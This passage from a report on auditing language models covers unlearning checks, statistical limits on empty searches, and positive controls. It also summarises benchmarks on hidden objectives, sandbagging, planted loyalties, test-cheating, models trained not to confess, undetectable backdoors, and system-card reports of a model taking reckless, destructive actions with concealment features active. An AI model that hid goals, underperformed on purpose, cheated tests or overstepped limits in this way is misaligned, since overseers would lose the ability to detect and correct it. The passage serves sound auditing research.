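| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three tests detected the hidden facts, but they gave conflicting results on the real unlearning methods. After RMU, a probe recovered no more of the facts than it did from a model that had never learned them, yet the model relearned them even faster than the original model did. This relearning is stronger evidence of retention than recovering the concept of a cat, because one invented person's birthplace contains essentially no information about another's. Kaleem also subtracted the gain from retraining on people the model had never been taught, to account for general practice at the task.

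Output probabilities also distinguished the unlearned models from the never-taught model. A model that was never taught about a person should not give the correct city an especially low probability. After RMU, the correct city's log-probability was about 8 nats lower than in the never-taught model, or roughly 3,000 times less likely, and after NPO it was lower still. Some of this drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the scores for people the model had never been taught about, but the drop was larger for the people targeted by unlearning. Every unlearned model in the study showed this excess suppression, which an auditor can measure without access to activations.

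The study used small models and single-token answers, and the difference in relearning after NPO was modest. Some methods also damaged the models. On Qwen3, apart from one run, NPO met the study's limit on general damage only after Kaleem relaxed it, and a third method never met it. Probes may give different results for other kinds of data. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that forgotten data could still be read linearly after unlearning.

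For a large model, an auditor usually can't afford to train a second version without the concept. A cheaper approach is to teach a copy of the model some invented facts, remove them with the developer's method, and compare that copy with one that was never taught them. This would show whether the method removes facts or only hides them, and which tests can detect the difference. But the method might remove the invented facts more easily than facts about Estonia, because the model would have learned the invented facts during brief extra training, whereas it learned about Estonia from many texts over its whole training.

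## Writing the finding, with its error rates

An auditor who reports only that a search found nothing gives readers no way to tell a thorough search from a careless one. Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers not to conclude from such a trial that the drug can't cause the effect. They should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. An auditor can ask similar questions about a search for a concept, and use the answers to calculate how common the concept could still be.

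### A limit on how often the concept is active

Suppose the auditor has a detector for a concept, such as a probe or a group of latents, and it flags none of $n$ texts drawn independently from a stated collection. If the detector flags a random text with probability $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

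$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The detector also misses some instances. If the concept is active on a share $q$ of the texts and the detector's recall is $s$, the detector flags a share of at least $qs$. Therefore

$$qs \le \frac{3}{n}, \qquad q \le \frac{3}{ns}.$$

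With 10,000 texts and a recall of 0.7, the limit is 3/7,000, or about 0.043%. This is roughly one text in 2,300.

The recall is itself an estimate. If the detector caught 700 of 1,000 labelled instances, its true recall could be as low as 0.67. Allowing for this uncertainty as well as sampling error, while keeping 95% confidence overall, raises the limit from 0.043% to 0.055%. Dependence between samples can raise it much more. Sentences from one article tend to share a topic, so 10,000 sentences from 200 articles may give little more information than 200 independent samples, which would put the limit at about 3/(200 × 0.7), or 2.1%. False positives don't change the limit, provided that someone reading the flagged texts can recognise a genuine instance, which is much harder for a hidden goal than for Estonia.

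The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If 300 of the texts are about sport and the detector flags none of them, the limit for sports texts is 1% before the correction for recall. The limit for an unobserved event can be well above the event's true frequency, so it is not an estimate of that frequency.

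The calculation puts an upper limit on how often the concept is active on texts like those in the sample. It does not show whether the model has the concept. If one web page in 50,000 mentions Estonia, a random sample of 10,000 pages has about an 82% chance of containing no mention, and even a working Estonia feature would then have nothing to activate it. An auditor testing for the feature should sample texts that do mention Estonia. Finding no activations would then mean that the feature is active on at most 0.043% of such texts. An auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know which inputs would activate it, so even a very low limit may not be evidence that the goal is absent.

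### Positive controls

The formula requires a value for recall, but the auditor can't measure recall on a model that lacks the concept, because there are no true instances to find. The auditor can instead measure it on *positive controls*, copies of the model with a known concept planted in them.

1. One team trains a set of copies, each with a different planted concept, and prepares some further copies with nothing planted.
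2. A second team receives the copies in random order and runs the whole audit on each, with the same tools and budget as for the real model.
3. The second team writes down its findings before learning what the first team planted.
4. Both teams count how many planted concepts the audit found, and how often it reported a concept in an empty copy.

Recall here is the share of planted concepts that the audit finds, whereas $s$ was the share of texts that one detector flags. If the true recall is $r$, the chance of finding all 20 planted concepts is $r^{20}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $r \approx 0.86$, the 95% lower bound on recall.

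| Planted concepts found | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.72 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Few audits have used enough controls to support a strong claim. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team of auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. The game used ten models and one team, and the researchers say it gives no quantitative guarantees. SAEs and some other techniques showed promise only after everyone knew which models were underperforming, and the researchers do not consider this strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge. An auditor should likewise not count a planted concept as detected if the team found it only after learning the answer.

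The lower bound also applies only to concepts like the planted ones, and how a concept is planted can affect how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often across methods. They then applied *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

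The oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% when a fresh model had learned the quirk only by imitating a quirky model's outputs, and 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted habit would arise. An auditor who planted controls by the easiest method could therefore overestimate recall several times. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

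A badly made control can also make an audit too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a control should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and produce natural text and activations. They re-examined 19 of the models with quirks and found that the logit lens revealed more of the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But some models trained on documents about the false cake facts had traces of the topic in their activations on unrelated text, which would make an audit unrealistically easy. To reduce the damage from training, they take a weighted average of the trained and original weights, though this can also weaken the planted behaviour.

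Controls do not protect against someone who deliberately hides a behaviour from auditors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some behaviours that no efficient test can detect.

### What auditing benchmarks have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known audit of a planted objective. The researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, then asked four teams to find that objective without being told what it was. Three succeeded, with SAEs among their tools. Such an audit can therefore work, but with only four attempts, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 0.25. All four teams also examined the same objective, so the result is weak evidence about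 audits for other objectives.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They made four models for each behaviour. They trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to stop it from disclosing it. The agent could chat with the model in every set-up and had one extra tool in most. With each set-up, it audited each model 16 times and gave ten guesses at the behaviour each time.

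With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and needed no access to activations. The table shows how the average success rate changed with five tools that do use activations: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. KTO is a training method that explicitly penalises confessions.

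| Planted with | Trained not to confess by | Change from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating better answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating better answers | Under 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Internal tools can lower the success rate by distracting the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. In other cases the agent failed to use evidence the tools had provided. For the model that cheated on tests, SAEs revealed latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. This kind of miss would show up only in a control that covers the whole audit, including how people or agents interpret the tools.

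SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts. On the same model, activation oracles succeeded 14 times, and two of the tools that need no access to the model's internals succeeded 15 times.

These rates determine how much an empty search should change anyone's mind. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, models whose hidden behaviours were planted with conversations and which were trained with KTO. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a hidden behaviour is as likely as not, and the audit never raises a false alarm. At that success rate, an empty search lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 50% to 44%. At the 86.6% success rate of the best tool on the easiest models, it would lower the probability to 12%. Both figures are probably too favourable, because the agent was counted as successful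 if any of its ten guesses was right, and an auditor of a real model would not know which guess to believe.

Some apparent benefits of internal tools may come from asking the model better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark in *Pando* to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the questions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten facts in the prompt. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others.

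When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they did not, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones the model used, much as a probe can detect information that a model ignores. The way the copies were trained may explain some of the failure. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of them and found that training had harmed their general chat ability. When the team retrained the copies by another method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most.

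Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that arose in ordinary use. In one case, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma 3 27B to misread a short function, and the error almost vanished when the researchers renamed the parameters. An agent had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with activation oracles, SAEs or *natural-language autoencoders*, which describe an activation in words, than with the transcript alone.

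This is weaker evidence about concept searches than it may seem. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. An auditor checking only whether a concept is present doesn't need that causal link. However, these concepts were usually visible in the transcript too, so the study doesn't show that the tools can find a concept that isn't visible there.

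### Joint misses across layers

An auditor may want to combine detectors from several layers. Suppose three detectors for Estonia, at layers 2, 9 and 11, each miss 30% of the texts that mention it. If their misses are independent, all three miss only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of those texts. If they all miss the same texts, the joint miss rate is 30%, no better than that of one detector.

The true figure probably lies between the two, because the detectors' misses are likely to overlap. A feature that keeps much the same direction from layer to layer gives each detector much the same signal, and dictionaries trained on the same texts tend to lack latents for the same rare subtypes. The auditor measures the joint miss rate by running all the detectors on the same labelled texts and counting the texts that every detector misses, rather than by multiplying the separate miss rates.

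Suppose all three detectors miss 180 of 1,000 labelled texts. The table's last column gives the limit on how often the concept is active if no detector flags any of 10,000 new texts.

| Assumption | Joint miss rate | Combined recall | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 2.7% | 0.973 | 0.031% |
| Measured, in this example | 18% | 0.82 | 0.037% |
| Same misses | 30% | 0.70 | 0.043% |

The overall limit hardly depends on the assumption. The greater danger is that the joint misses belong to one subtype. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 labelled texts are about Tallinn, and the detectors jointly miss 170 of them. Combined recall on the Tallinn texts is then 0.15. If 2,000 of the 10,000 new texts are about Tallinn, the limit for them is 3/(2,000 × 0.15) = 1%, about 27 times the overall limit.

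Whole audits can also miss the same concept. On the hardest models in AuditBench, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped to find it. Repeating an audit doesn't solve this. If attempts with a 22% success rate were independent, at least one of 16 would succeed 98% of the time. But success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. Auditors should therefore also count the planted concepts that every method missed.

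An auditor could instead use one tool that reads several layers at once, which leaves only one miss rate to measure. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended these tools to use several layers and token positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims. Together, the changes improved results on tests such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model. Longer training made some auditing results worse, so an auditor should measure recall on the final version of the tool.

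### How developers word their findings

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is a positive finding, so the main risk is a false positive, and recall matters little.

Statements about absence are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This means the tests detected no such properties, and its value depends on what they could have detected. The risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to claiming absence. In it, Anthropic says it does not think the model has "dangerous coherent goals" that would make sabotage more likely, and rates the overall risk as very low but not negligible.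 Anthropic states this as a belief, and lists alignment audits and internal monitoring among the safeguards rather than relying on internal evidence alone.

*Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier system card, describes a case that combines both kinds of statement. When Claude Mythos Preview took certain destructive actions, features associated with concealment and manipulation were active. Anthropic was still "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing hidden goals. The active features are evidence of concealment, but not of the motive for it.

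None of these statements includes a recall or an upper limit, and verbal grades are a poor substitute. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Readers cannot tell how large that difference is, but they could judge it better if the card also included the number of planted goals the same audit had found.

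### A model finding for Estonia

In the invented finding below, a developer has edited a copy of GPT-2 small to remove the concept "mentions of Estonia", and the auditors have found no sign of the concept. They also ran three detectors from the original model on the edited copy, which produced the figure of 0.82.

| Item | What the auditors report |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the edited copy, no linear probe, single latent or group of up to ten latents distinguishes English texts that mention Estonia from matched texts about Latvia and Lithuania with an AUROC of 0.75 or more. |
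| Layers | Probes covered all 12 layers. Dictionaries covered layers 2, 9 and 11, which the auditors chose by testing similar concepts. |
| Dictionaries | The auditors trained SAEs on the edited copy, with two widths and two random seeds at each of the three layers. |
| Detector recall | The three original detectors had a combined recall of 0.82 on the original model. They flagged none of 10,000 texts about Estonia in the edited copy. If the edit did not change their recall, the feature they detect is active on at most 0.037% of such texts, or 1% of those about Tallinn. |
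| Audit recall | In a blind test, the same search found 18 of 20 invented countries that another team had taught to copies of the model and then hidden. Recall for concepts like these is at least 0.72. The search raised no false alarms in 10 empty copies, so the false-alarm rate is at most 26%. |
| Interventions | Erasing the best candidate direction at every layer changed predictions no more than erasing random directions of matched size. Retraining the copy on 200 facts about Estonia did not improve its answers about 200 others. |
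| Exclusions | The claim does not cover nonlinear encodings, other languages, or behaviour that someone designed to escape these tests. The auditors do not claim that the activations contain no information about Estonia. |

If the developer's summary has room for only one sentence, it could read: "Auditors found no sign that the edited model linearly represents mentions of Estonia in English text, using a search that found 18 of 20 concepts hidden in test copies."
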